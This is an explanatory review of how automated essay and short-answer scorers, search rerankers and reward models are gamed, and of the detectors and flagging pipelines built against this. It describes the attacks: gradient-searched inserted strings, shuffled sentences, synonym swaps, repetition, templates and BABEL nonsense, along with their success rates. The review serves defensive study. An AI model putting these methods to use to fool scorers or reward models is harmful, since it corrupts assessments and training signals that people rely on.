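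The researchers simulated three strategies for a student who does not know the diagnosis: copying words from the question, summarizing the case, and listing a correct answer together with plausible wrong ones. The examination's rules count such a list as incorrect. In one experiment they added examples of all three strategies to the training data, and in another they left out the strategy that they were going to test. The table shows how often ACTA wrongly accepted the answers:

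| Strategy | No adversarial training | Trained on all three | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Correct and wrong answers mixed | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Training on all three strategies helped against each. When a strategy was left out of the training data, the scorer kept most of the improvement against summaries and mixed answers but lost all of it against copied words.

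Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues infer that training on the more successful strategies protects better than training on the weaker ones, but their figures do not separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the amount of data. They had 14,657 answers made of copied words, but only 573 summaries and 584 mixed answers. Leaving out the copied words therefore removed more than nine-tenths of the artificial examples, which may explain why ACTA did not improve in that case. The largest drop, from 43.5% to 6.7%, came after training on the two supposedly weaker strategies.

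The researchers also combined ACTA's output with that of four BERT models trained on medical or scientific text. When they used a regression to weight the five outputs, the rates for omitted strategies were 4.0%, 2.9% and 6.8%, in the order of the table. The combination helped most with copied words, where training on the other strategies had failed.

The training appears to have only slightly worsened the scoring of honest answers. ACTA's F1, a measure that combines missed correct answers with wrongly accepted ones, was 0.9845 before the training and 0.98 after it in the second experiment. Because the second figure is rounded, the actual drop could be almost 0.01.

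ACTA's design may make it unusually easy to defend. Each artificial answer is added to its list of marked examples, where a gaming answer can match it, and most answers to a question contain the same few medical terms. A neural essay scorer has no such list, and essays vary far more than diagnoses do. The gaming answers were also simulated, so the experiment does not show how ACTA would handle real students' attempts.

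As an alternative, the researchers gave GPT-4 the question and the answer and asked for a mark, with no special training. On 100 answers of each kind, it wrongly accepted 11% of the copied words, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed answers. It did worst on copied words, the strategy that ACTA handled best. In some of these errors, GPT-4 apparently inferred the diagnosis from the question and gave the student credit for it. It also accepted 6% of the incorrect answers from real students.

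### Inserted text and small edits

A more recent study, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026), compares a wider range of attacks. It does not cover essay scorers, but the models it covers also reduce a text to one number. Some rank search results, and others, called reward models, rate chatbot answers so that developers can use the ratings in training.

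One kind of attack makes crude edits, such as misspelling, deleting or repeating words, and keeps those that raise the score. It succeeds if a bad text ends up above a good one. The other kind inserts an unrelated sentence into a good text and succeeds if the score rises at all. The table gives the success rates against one type of search model, a reranker, and against a reward model, so lower is better:

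| Training | Reranker: crude edits | Reranker: inserted sentence | Reward model: crude edits | Reward model: inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 21.1% | 93.3% | 2.33% |
| With crude edits | 75.6% | 23.0% | 67.0% | 1.79% |
| With inserted text | 96.2% | 0.20% | 85.0% | 0.03% |
| Four methods combined | 80.8% | 0.32% | 62.7% | 0.03% |

Training against one kind of attack gave the reranker no protection against the other, but gave the reward model some protection, whichever kind it was trained on. Crude edits had high success rates partly because the attack could try up to 256 variants in each of 512 rounds. Tamber and colleagues emphasize that none of their methods was fully robust against any attack.

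The combined training added two methods, one that swaps words using the model's internal workings and one that slightly shifts the word embeddings. It protected against both kinds of attack with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks, where the reranker's average result rose from 61.5 to 62.4 and the reward model's fell from 63.3 to 62.9. A developer of an essay scorer who expects both padded and disordered essays would probably do best to train on both, rather than rely on one to protect against the other.

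The study also avoids the problem of choosing a mark for each damaged text. For crude edits, word swaps and inserted sentences, the training only requires that the damaged version should not score higher than the original. If *s* is the model's score and *w* sets the strength of the training, the added penalty is

*w* · max(0, *s*(damaged) − *s*(original))²

If the original scores 0.60 and a padded version 0.70, the penalty is 0.01*w*. If the padded version scores 0.50, there is no penalty.

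For essays, this rule would discourage rewards for padding, but it would not cure overstability. A scorer that ignores order gives 0.80 to a good essay and 0.80 to its shuffled copy, and the penalty is zero. The rule would need a margin, *m*, by which the damaged version has to score lower:

*w* · max(0, *s*(damaged) − *s*(original) + *m*)²

With a margin of 0.3, the two equal scores would produce a penalty of 0.09*w*, and training would push them apart. The developer would still have to choose the margin, which should be smaller for an essay with two paragraphs swapped than for one with every sentence out of place.

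## Can a separate model recognize manipulated essays?

Adding a detector, unlike retraining, cannot make the scorer less accurate on honest essays. In 2021, Singla and colleagues built two detectors, one for each failing they had measured: oversensitivity and overstability. Their attribution detector uses the scorer's own calculations to look for inserted word strings, which exploit oversensitivity. Their perplexity detector measures how unusual an essay's language is to look for damaged essays, such as shuffled ones, that an overstable scorer rates too highly.

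### How integrated gradients divide a score

The attribution detector uses integrated gradients, which divides an essay's score among its words. Each word's share is its attribution. The method moves in small steps from an empty essay, which should score zero, to the real one. At each step, the program calculates how strongly the score responds to each word.

Let *F* be the scorer, *x* the list of numbers that represents the essay's words, and *b* the list for the empty essay, which is all zeros. The attribution of number *i* is

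IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂*F*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ] dα

As α runs from 0 to 1, the input changes from the empty essay to the real one. The bracketed expression is the gradient, the rate at which the score rises when number *i* increases slightly. The integral averages this rate over the path, and multiplying by *x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ turns the average into a share of the score. A word's embedding contains many numbers, so the word's attribution is the sum of their attributions. Singla and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 to 50 steps and kept the error below 5%.

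As a small example, take the three-word essay "Censorship harms readers" and represent each word by a single number, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. Suppose the scorer computes

*F* = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂*x*₃

"Censorship" adds 0.2 by itself, while "harms" and "readers" together add 0.5 only if both are present, so the essay scores 0.7. The gradient for "censorship" is 0.2 all along the path. The gradient for "harms" is 0.5*x*₃, which rises from 0 to 0.5 along the path and averages 0.25. The same is true of "readers". The attributions are therefore 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.7.

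Using only the gradients at the end of the path would give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, a total of 1.2, because each of the last two words would get credit for the whole 0.5. Averaging over the path divides that credit between them. If a real scorer gives the empty essay slightly more than zero, the attributions add up to the difference between the full essay's score and the empty essay's score. A word that lowers the score has a negative attribution.

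### Recognizing inserted strings

Singla and colleagues measured attributions in 150 essays from all eight ASAP prompts. On average, the inserted words received three times as much attribution as the words of a normal essay. A fixed limit on the attribution of a single word would still be a poor detector, because honest essays have uneven attributions too. In the BERT scorer, most of the attribution fell on markers that BERT adds around the text. In the memory network, small words such as "to" and "of" had higher attributions than words about the subject.

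The researchers therefore trained an LSTM to recognize the pattern. It takes the attributions for each word in order and outputs a value between 0 and 1, where a high value means the essay probably contains an inserted string. The training data included copies of the same essay with different strings, and none of the strings in the test essays had appeared in training. Because the LSTM receives only the attributions and not the words, it can recognize a string's effect on the scorer even if that string wasn't in its training data.

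They tested the detector on all 24 combinations of three scorers and eight prompts, with 600 examples per prompt, half of them manipulated. The detector's average accuracy was 94.3%. For comparison, they trained another LSTM on BERT's embeddings of the words. The table gives the results for the BERT scorer. Precision is the share of flagged essays that were manipulated, and recall is the share of manipulated essays that the detector flagged.

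| Essay prompt | Input to the detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embeddings | 71% | 80% | 63% |
| 2 | Attributions | 90% | 84% | 99% |
| 6 | Attributions | 94% | 90% | 96% |
| 8 | Embeddings | 60% | 68% | 34% |
| 8 | Attributions | 99% | 96% | 100% |

On two of the three prompts, attributions mainly improved recall. For prompt 8, the embedding detector missed two-thirds of the manipulated stories, while the attribution detector missed almost none. The embedding detector's figures for prompt 6 are illegible in the 2021 preprint because the digits of different numbers run together.

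### From a balanced test to an examination

These precision figures apply only when half of the essays are manipulated. For a real examination, the false positive rate, the share of honest essays that the detector wrongly flags, is more useful. Singla and colleagues do not report it, but with equal numbers of honest and manipulated essays it follows from the other two:

false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

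For prompt 2, this is 0.99 × 0.16 / 0.84, or about 19%. Suppose 10,000 students take a test and 100 of them insert a string:

| Essay prompt | False positive rate | Manipulated essays caught | Honest essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 99 of 100 | about 1,870 of 9,900 |
| 6 | 11% | 96 of 100 | about 1,060 of 9,900 |
| 8 | 4% | 100 of 100 | about 410 of 9,900 |

The published figures are rounded, so these rates are approximate. On prompt 2, only one flagged essay in 20 would be manipulated, and people would have to read almost a fifth of all the essays. The joint network of Farag and colleagues wrongly flagged only 0.382% of honest essays, but it caught just over half of the shuffled ones. A testing program could flag fewer honest essays by raising the LSTM value needed to flag an essay. It would then miss some manipulated essays, but how many is unknown because the published results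 cover only one setting.

The test also used new strings but not a new kind of attack, since a single search procedure that relies on the scorer's gradients produced them all. A student might instead insert a list of impressive words learned from a website, and those words could have different attributions. Honest essays with a few harmless words inserted would also have been useful. Without them, the detector may partly have learned to recognize any words that don't belong, including those a student leaves behind when editing in a hurry.

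The detector also needs access to the scorer's internal workings, which the company running the scorer has but a school buying its scores does not. Some scorers have no useful gradients, including the two-stage system of Liu, Xu and Zhu, whose final score comes from decision trees. Calculating the attributions takes 20 to 50 steps per essay, which is far slower than scoring alone. If the company retrains its scorer, the attributions may change, and the detector will probably need retraining too.

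Detectors of this kind are common outside essay scoring. In *NeuroTrace*, a study of manipulated inputs to neural networks in general, Ben Hmida, Hailemariam and colleagues (2026) observe that most existing detectors rely on signals from individual layers, such as attribution scores. No one appears to have published a test of the attribution detector on a newer essay scorer.

The detector is unlikely to recognize a shuffled essay, because shuffling barely changes each word's attribution. To detect shuffling, Singla and colleagues needed a measure that did not come from the scorer.

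### Perplexity

Perplexity combines the probabilities that a language model such as GPT-2 assigns to the words of a text. For a text of *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/4, 1/10, 1/2 and 1/125. The perplexity is the fourth root of 4 × 10 × 2 × 125, which is 10. This means the model's average uncertainty per word is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely words. If someone replaces the third word with an odd synonym that has a probability of 1/32, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity doubles to 20.

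Singla and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on student essays, so that ordinary student grammar and vocabulary would not raise its perplexity. They then computed the perplexity of every essay. They expected it to be higher for essays with shuffled sentences or replaced words, and for the fluent nonsense of the BABEL generator, than for normal essays.

Perplexity is an average, so a short inserted string changes it little. If a 350-word essay has a perplexity of 50, inserting three words that each have a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises it only to about 53, assuming nothing else changes. That is well within the normal variation between students. Twenty such words would raise it to about 75. The attribution detector is therefore still needed for short strings.

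### The isolation forest

The researchers used an isolation forest to decide which perplexities are abnormal. This is a collection of decision trees that learns from normal examples alone. Each tree splits the values into two groups at a random cut-off between the lowest and the highest, then splits each group in the same way until every value is on its own. An unusual value tends to end up alone after only a few splits.

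Six essays might have perplexities of 30, 32, 35, 38, 40 and 95. A random cut-off between 30 and 95 has about an 85% chance of falling between 40 and 95, which isolates the last essay immediately. The essay with a perplexity of 35 has close neighbors on both sides and usually takes several more cuts to isolate.

The forest averages the number of divisions over all its trees. If *E*(*h*) is this average for an essay and *n* is the number of essays used to build each tree, the anomaly score is

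*s* = 2^(−*E*(*h*) / *c*(*n*)), with *c*(*n*) = 2(ln(*n* − 1) + 0.5772) − 2(*n* − 1)/*n*

The term *c*(*n*) is roughly the number of divisions that a typical value needs, which is 10.2 for trees built from 256 essays. An essay that takes 10.2 divisions on average has a score of 0.5, and one that takes three has a score of 0.82. A score closer to 1 means the essay is more abnormal.

The last choice is where to draw the line. Singla and colleagues set the forest's contamination factor, the share of training essays assumed to be abnormal, to 1%. The forest then puts its cut-off where about 1% of the training essays count as abnormal. They tested it on new normal essays and three kinds of altered ones:

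| Result | Prompt 2 | Prompt 6 | Prompt 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal essays accepted | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Shuffled essays caught | 100% | 98% | 98.9% |
| Synonym-altered essays caught | 82.5% | 80% | 83% |
| BABEL essays caught | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers set the detector to accept close to 99% of normal essays, so the more informative result is how many altered essays it caught at that setting. In the imaginary test with 10,000 students, if 100 of them handed in shuffled essays, the detector would catch 98 to 100 of those and wrongly flag 40 to 90 honest ones. People could easily read all the flagged essays.

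In the synonym test, a program replaced words from the top and bottom 10% of each essay's words by attribution. The replacements had similar embeddings, but such words are often poor synonyms. The detector missed almost one in five of these essays, though some may not have needed flagging, since the two human raters did not always think such essays should score lower.

### Doubts about the shuffling result

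The result for shuffled essays is much better than one would expect. In the earlier example of a 350-word essay, shuffling the sentences put about 69 words into an unfamiliar context. To double the essay's perplexity, the shuffle would have to make each of those words about 34 times less probable. The perplexity of honest essays may well vary by a factor of two because some students spell badly or use rare words. Laban and colleagues got good results with GPT-2 by comparing two versions of one text, whereas here the model has to distinguish a single shuffled essay from the essays of all other students.

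GPT-2's estimates also depend on earlier sentences, so a shuffle could affect more than 69 words. Another possible explanation is that some of the essays had their words shuffled. Singla and colleagues refer readers to an earlier part of their paper for the shuffling method. That part covers both shuffled sentences and shuffled words, and they do not report results for the two separately. Scrambling words greatly raises perplexity, so a detection rate near 100% would be unsurprising. The figures are therefore weak evidence that perplexity can identify grammatical sentences in the wrong order.

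In the 2023 journal version, Singla and colleagues still describe both detectors as highly accurate. But the perplexity results come from one collection of essays, and programs produced the altered essays in the table.

### Unusual language and bad writing

The perplexity detector needs no access to the scorer, so a school could use it alongside any commercial product. It also needs no examples of gaming, because the forest is trained only on honest essays. The attribution detector needs both examples and advance knowledge of the attack, which *PASA* (2024), a study of manipulated images, identifies as the main weakness of detectors trained on both honest and manipulated inputs.

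But honest students can also use unusual language, and a detector may wrongly flag their essays. The 1% of essays with the most abnormal perplexities will include some by poor spellers, people writing in a second language and students with an original style. In a small pilot by Singla and colleagues, the detectors had difficulty with bad grammar, which can be a sign of manipulation or of limited English. A detector with an overall false positive rate of 1% could therefore have a much higher rate for some groups, and Singla and colleagues do not report whose essays were wrongly flagged.

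However, much bad writing is not unusual. An essay can use familiar phrases and correct grammar but still have no argument or miss the question. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that GPT-2's perplexity hardly distinguished passages that drifted to another topic from harmless paraphrases. Memorized passages are also hard to detect, since someone probably wrote them to sound like a good essay.

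The forest flags any isolated value, so it can also flag an essay with exceptionally low perplexity. This matters for machine-written text, which tends to be very predictable, and for essays that repeat themselves, because GPT-2 assigns high probabilities to a passage it has just processed. If the first copy of an essay has a perplexity of 50 and an exact repeat has a perplexity of 2, the two together have a perplexity of √(50 × 2), or 10. A detector that only checked for high values would accept such an essay, but the forest might flag it. Singla and colleagues do not report results for repetition in their table.

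### Later detectors

Repeating text is a more effective trick than adding impressive words, at least against one newer scorer. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested a scorer built on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, with 10,356 student essays on a scale of 1 to 6. Adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays lowered the score by 0.09 on average, while repeating the whole essay once raised it by 0.93.

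This doesn't prove that inserted strings have stopped working. Ravindran and Choi chose words by their frequency in good essays, while Singla and colleagues used the scorer's gradients to search for the most effective strings. The gradient attack is much stronger, but few students could carry it out. A testing program that installed only an attribution detector would protect itself against this rare attack, with no evidence that the detector also catches copied text. Ravindran and Choi point out that simple software can find duplicated text before scoring.

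Other researchers measure abnormality from many numbers at once. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) combines a scorer with a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. If *z* is the list of numbers that represents an essay, μ the average list for normal essays and Σ a table of how much the numbers vary and move together, the distance is

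*D* = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ))

This makes a difference count for less when normal essays vary a lot in that respect. Suppose two unrelated numbers represent each essay, both with an average of 0 and with standard deviations of 1 and 5. An essay at (4, 0) has a distance of 4, while one at (0, 5) has a distance of 1.

The researchers report that the detector effectively distinguished normal essays from BABEL text, essays with repeated sentences, essays with unrelated sentences in the middle, and fluent off-topic essays written by GPT models. It was less effective on one collection where the altered essays repeated only a few sentences, because they were very similar to the originals. Perplexity has the same weakness with short inserted strings.

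Singla and colleagues cite earlier work on spoken tests. Yoon and Xie (2014) used similarity measures to find responses that a machine should not score, and Malinin and colleagues (2017) had a neural scorer estimate its own uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates can also be used to send responses to human raters, but the estimated uncertainty may be low for a manipulated essay that the model scores wrongly.

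The most practical recent detector searches for known text rather than abnormal text. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, built it for the Pearson Test of English, which people take for study, work or residency abroad. Some test takers memorize a template, an all-purpose essay with gaps for the topic. A typical template has advanced vocabulary, varied sentences and few errors, so its language resembles that of a good essay.

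The detector has a list of templates, divided into shorter pieces because test takers mix parts of several. It compares each run of words in a response with the templates and with the question, allowing for small changes in spelling or wording. It then counts the words that match neither. If 120 words of a 200-word response match a template and another 30 repeat the question, only 50 words, or 25%, appear to be the test taker's own. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, uses six such counts and percentages to predict whether the response relies heavily on templates. Samant and colleagues chose this design over a retrained BERT model because they expected BERT to learn the particular templates in its training data. With their design, they can add a template to the list without retraining.

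Samant and colleagues trained the detector on 213 responses and tested it on 106. It caught 32 of the 55 that experts had labeled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. Its recall of 58.2% is far below the rates that Singla and colleagues report, but Samant and colleagues set the detector to avoid false positives, and these were real test responses. The test was small, so even a detector with a false positive rate of nearly 6% would have had a 5% chance of flagging none of the 51. Before using the detector, Pearson manually checks a sample of flagged responses from recent tests.

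Some of the missed responses contained templates that were not on the list, and others had less template text than the ones the detector flagged. People also find it hard to decide whether a response contains templated text. In a separate exercise with 4,000 responses, two readings agreed in 77% of cases, with a kappa of 0.446. Raters often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they read it, and recognize it only after seeing nearly the same words from several more test takers.

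## How do testing programs flag off-topic, gibberish and other unusual responses?

Testing programs were dealing with unusual responses long before researchers built detectors for neural scorers, and many of these responses aren't attempts to game the scorer. Students submit an empty page, misread the question, paste in the wrong essay, or write a note to the computer explaining that they don't need to take this part of the test. A scorer would still score many of these texts, so programs add mostly simple checks. A response that fails one may go to a human rater, go back to the student or get an automatic zero.

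### The route from submission to score

An automated scoring system captures the response, computes features from it and turns the features into a score. In *Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications*, Yoon, Cahill and colleagues (2018) explain how ETS can add a filter after each step. Filters after the first step look for blank responses, the wrong language, random keystrokes, copies of the question, memorized material and off-topic text. After the second step, the system can hold back a response that one of its components failed to process, for example if the grammar parser could not analyze the sentences. After the third, it can hold back a score that the scorer rates as uncertain.

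In ETS's high-stakes tests, as Yoon and colleagues described them in 2018, a person came before any of this. An essay took the following route:

1. A human rater read it. If the rater judged it unscorable, for example because it was off-topic or gibberish, a second person decided what to do and e-rater produced no score.
2. If the rater gave it a valid score, e-rater checked the order of its parts of speech. Random keystrokes and foreign languages produce sequences that hardly ever occur in English.
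3. E-rater computed its features and compared the essay with the ones in its training data. It flagged an essay that differed too much in length, vocabulary or other respects, and one for which a component reported unreliable output.
4. A human rater judged the essays flagged in step 3, and e-rater scored the rest.

Yoon and colleagues counted the flags in more than two million essays from a test of English proficiency, where final scores run from 0 to 5:

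| Filter | Share of essays flagged | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 0.47% | 0.04 |
| Automatic check for text that isn't English | 0.02% | 0.96 |
| Too different from the training essays | 0.95% | 2.65 |
| Unreliable output from a component | 0.06% | 1.09 |

Human raters had already removed most of the gibberish, so the 0.02% doesn't measure how common gibberish is or how well the automatic check would work alone. The flag for unusual essays is the most frequent of the four, and the essays it flags score 2.65 on average, a little over half of the maximum. ETS set this flag cautiously, and Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes picks out reasonable essays. An earlier ETS study, *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty* (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016), found that some of e-rater's flags were more consistent than others in identifying responses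 that the machine and human raters would score differently.

Texas reverses the order and starts with the machine. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers the state's reading and writing tests of April 2024, with 9.69 million written responses, most of them short answers. An engine from the testing company Cambium Assessment scored all of them, and human raters then scored 28.2% again. Four rules decided which responses a person would read:

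- An essay of fewer than nine words got a zero, and nobody read it.
- About 10% of responses went to human raters at random.
- Responses with unusual patterns or scores went to expert raters.
- Responses for which the engine's confidence was in the lowest tenth went to human raters.

When a person scored a response, that score replaced the engine's. Raters did not see the engine's score, so it could not influence them. The random sample was meant for monitoring the engine and the raters, but it also offers some protection against gaming that the filters miss. If 100 gamed responses were not flagged, people would still read about ten of them, and might notice a new trick.

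One of the Texas flags, called Out of Vocabulary, agreed so closely with the human raters that the Texas Education Agency is considering no longer sending responses with that flag to a person. The agency also plans to refine the other two flags of this kind, which agreed with the raters less closely.

Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor uses fixed rules and statistics to check for responses that are unlike the rest. Cahill and colleagues, summarizing a 2013 account by Lochbaum and colleagues, note that the testing program can choose how strict this check is, for example making it stricter for an important examination than for classroom use.

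Classroom tools have no human raters, only a teacher who may look at the result. Vantage's writing program, MY Access, withholds the score from an essay that is too short, off-topic, repetitious or copied from the question, according to *Nonscorable Essays (n/a)* (2025). *Types of Flagged Essays in the Portfolio with Samples and Solutions* (2026) describes another flag, "major syntax errors", for essays with words in a non-standard order for their parts of speech, too many grammar errors, or few or no periods in a long text. A rule like this should catch scrambled words but would miss shuffled sentences, since each sentence is still grammatical. It also flags honest students who haven't yet learned to punctuate.

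The consequences of a flag are mild. In Vantage's *Updating Scores on Flagged Writing Assigned by Teachers* (2026), a flag is a reason for the teacher to talk to the student and ask for a revision. According to an undated ETS page for e-rater users, the engine sometimes returns a score with a message that the essay is not typical of others on the topic, and the writer decides how to interpret the message.

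The Vantage guides show that checks for length, repetition, copied questions and off-topic text were in use in 2025 and 2026. Pearson's template detector, which Samant and colleagues described in September 2025, is also recent. The ETS route dates from 2018 and the Texas rules from spring 2024, so details of both may have changed.

### Comparing an essay with the question and with other essays

A word count can identify essays that are too short, but detecting off-topic ones requires a comparison. Higgins, Burstein and Attali (2006) describe the best-documented method in *Identifying off-topic student essays without topic-specific training data*. They worked on Criterion, ETS's online writing service for schools, where the most common off-topic essay was a ramble unrelated to the question. They attribute many of these essays to boredom or hostility to the teacher.

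Their basic tool, content vector analysis, measures how far two texts use the same words in the same proportions. It ignores very common words such as "the" and gives every other word a weight:

weight = (1 + log *tf*) · log(*D* / *df*)

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs in the text, *D* is the number of documents in a large reference collection and *df* is the number of those that contain the word. If a student uses a word four times, its weight, using natural logarithms, is about 5.5 when one document in ten contains it but only 0.25 when nine in ten do. Sharing a rare word with the question therefore counts for much more than sharing a common one.

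The similarity of an essay *e* and a question *q* is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

similarity = (*e* · *q*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*q*‖)

In an invented example, the question has weights of 3 for "library" and 4 for "censorship", and an essay has weights of 3 for "library" and 4 for "novels". They share only "library", so their similarity is 3 × 3 / (5 × 5) = 0.36. An essay about patience that uses neither of the question's words has a similarity of 0.

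At the time, Criterion compared each new essay with the question and with 200 to 300 human-scored essays on the same question. It flagged the new essay if both its similarity to the question and its highest similarity to any of those essays fell a certain number of standard deviations below average. For example, if essays on a question have an average similarity of 0.30 to it, with a standard deviation of 0.08, an essay at 0.10 is 2.5 standard deviations below average.

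A newer method looked for words that are typical of one question. For each word, *S* is the share of essays on this question that contain it and *G* is the share of essays on all questions that do. An essay of *N* words gets the index

index = (1/*N*) Σ √(*S*ᵢ(1 − *G*ᵢ))

If 60% of the essays on a censorship question contain "censorship" but only 1% of all essays do, the word contributes √(0.60 × 0.99), or 0.77. "School" might occur in 50% of these essays and 60% of all essays, and would contribute 0.45. Words that occur in every essay or in none contribute nothing, so random keystrokes also lower the index. The program flags essays whose index is below a cut-off, such as the 5th percentile of the training essays.

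Both methods need essays on the same question, but teachers using Criterion could write their own questions and expect feedback at once. For these cases, Higgins and colleagues compared the essay with its own question and with 34 others. If its own question was among the ten most similar, the essay counted as on-topic. A separate classifier looked for bad faith, meaning rambles and copied questions. It used five features:

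- similarity to the question
- the number of words
- the share of words that are not in the question
- the variety of vocabulary
- signs that the student is talking to someone, such as "hello", "thanks" or the name of the test

Similarity alone would not have worked, because it is very high for a copied question and very low for a ramble.

The researchers tested all three methods on 8,000 school essays answering 36 questions, and on 3,138 bad-faith essays from admissions and English tests. They also used essays written for one question as off-topic answers to another.

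| Method | Honest essays flagged | Essays on another question missed | Bad-faith essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use in Criterion | 5.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Words typical of the question | 4.7% | 28.2% | 16.8% |
| No essays on the question needed | 6.8–9.6% | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The last method misses few essays written on another question largely because of its cut-off. For an essay on an unrelated question, the assigned question would rank in the top ten of 35 about 29% of the time by chance, close to the 22.9% the researchers measured. The better evidence for the method is that the assigned question ranked in the top ten for about 93% of honest essays.

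The results for bad-faith essays may be too favorable. Adults taking the GRE, the TOEFL or the GMAT (a business school admissions test) wrote those essays, while students in grades 6 to 12 wrote the honest ones. The classifier may have learned some differences between the two groups of writers. Higgins and colleagues assumed that off-topic essays differ from honest ones in basically the same ways at any age.

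### Short questions and misspelled answers

Off-topic essays are harder to detect by comparing them with the question when the question is only one sentence long. *Off-topic essay detection using short prompt texts* (Louis and Higgins, 2010) measured this effect on four kinds of ETS writing task. Louis and Higgins compared each essay with its own question and nine others, and accepted it as on-topic only if its own question was the most similar.

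| Writers | Average content words in the question | Honest essays flagged | Off-topic essays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners of English | 276 | 0.73% | 11.79% |
| Graduate school applicants | 60 | 0.20% | 6.20% |
| Graduate school applicants | 13 | 2.94% | 8.90% |
| Learners of English | 9 | 9.73% | 11.07% |

With one question in ten accepted, about 10% of off-topic essays should pass by chance, and the rates in the last column are all close to that. The share of on-topic essays wrongly flagged varies more. Nearly one in ten learners who answered a very short question on topic were flagged, about three times the rate for graduate school applicants with questions of similar length.

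Misspellings explain part of this gap. One of the questions included the claim that people were friendlier in the past. If a learner writes "frendly" throughout the essay, the program finds none of the question's key words in it. Louis and Higgins corrected misspellings of the question's words before making the comparison. They also expanded the question with related words, such as "friend", "smile" and "amiable", and gave each original word 20 times the frequency of an added one so that the additions would not dominate.

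Spelling correction alone reduced the share of learners wrongly flagged from 9.73% to 5.43%, and adding related words reduced it further to 4.66%. For the graduate school applicants, the added words helped more than spelling correction, and both together cut the rate from 2.94% to 1.47%. The share of off-topic essays missed hardly changed in either group.

All the off-topic essays in this study were sincere answers to a different question, so the results do not cover memorized passages that partly fit the assigned question. Content vector analysis also ignores word order, so an essay that uses the right words in nonsensical sentences passes as on-topic.

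### How ETS learned to detect BABEL essays

The BABEL generator builds nonsense essays around keywords from the question. In 2018, Cahill and colleagues set out to make e-rater flag these essays.

Researchers chose 100 questions, 20 from each of five writing tasks in three high-stakes tests, picked out the key terms by hand and generated more than 1,000 BABEL essays per question. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of these essays a 4 or a 5, and none of them triggered an existing flag. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammar, scored BABEL essays somewhat lower on three of the five tasks, but the scores were still far too high.

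For comparison, the researchers selected real essays that answered the same questions and that human raters had scored above zero. They roughly matched the distribution of e-rater scores to that of the BABEL essays, so that a classifier could not succeed just by learning that one group had higher scores. They then trained a random forest on 80% of the essays, using the features that e-rater already computes for scoring. It correctly classified all of the remaining 41,260 essays.

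A perfect result is less surprising in light of how different the two groups are. Cahill and colleagues measured the difference on each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap at all:

| E-rater feature | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary sophistication | 1.00 on all five |
| Grammaticality | 0.97–1.00 |
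| Word length | 0.97–0.99 |
| Organization | 0.39–0.77 |
| Spelling and other mechanics | 0.21–0.37 |

A value of 1.00 means that one vocabulary cut-off would separate almost all BABEL essays from almost all real ones within a task. The old scorer also had this information, but its linear formula gave credit for rare words and did not flag extreme amounts of them.

Cahill and colleagues then ran the classifier on 434,656 essays from actual tests to see whether the new flag would affect real test takers. Their detailed results add up to 90 flagged essays, or about one in every 4,800. The abstract reports 76, but that is the number for only one of the five tasks. Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 essays unscorable, given 31 a score of 1 and given one a score of 2, so the classifier flagged almost no writing that a person had thought acceptable.

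Of the 90 flags, 76 came from an English test task that asks people to summarize and compare two sources. Cahill and colleagues print part of one flagged essay, which contains rare words, many misspellings and some odd phrases. It has "perusing" where one would expect "reading", and "as takes after" for "as follows". Someone seems to have replaced the words of an existing text with near-synonyms. If so, the detector may have found a real attempt at gaming that it was not designed to catch.

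Because the classifier depends on the vocabulary of one generator, the researchers also tried a more general measure. They represented each content word by a word embedding and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of these words. Many pairs are related in a text about snow and winter holidays, but few are in a BABEL essay that calls holidays "boisterous to gluttony". On four of the tasks, the average was 0.092 to 0.096 for BABEL essays and 0.114 to 0.135 for real ones, and the two groups barely overlapped. On the summary task, the average was 0.093 for BABEL essays and 0.103 for real ones, and the groups overlapped much more, so any cut-off that caught most BABEL essays would also flag many real summaries.

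This measure detects unrelated words but not scrambled word order. It averages over all word pairs regardless of order, so a shuffled essay has the same value as the original.

### The dispute over the detector

In 2020, Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem", arguing that no test taker would hand in a BABEL essay. He thought its real purpose was public relations, because the detector let ETS suggest it had dealt with everything the nonsense essays had revealed.

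Perelman takes his main evidence from the ETS study itself. The flag does not change e-rater's scoring formula, and the 2016 version still gave almost every BABEL essay on the summary task a 5. Perelman argues that an engine that rates gibberish so highly does not measure whether writing has meaning, and that ETS should stop using it for tests of English and of future teachers.

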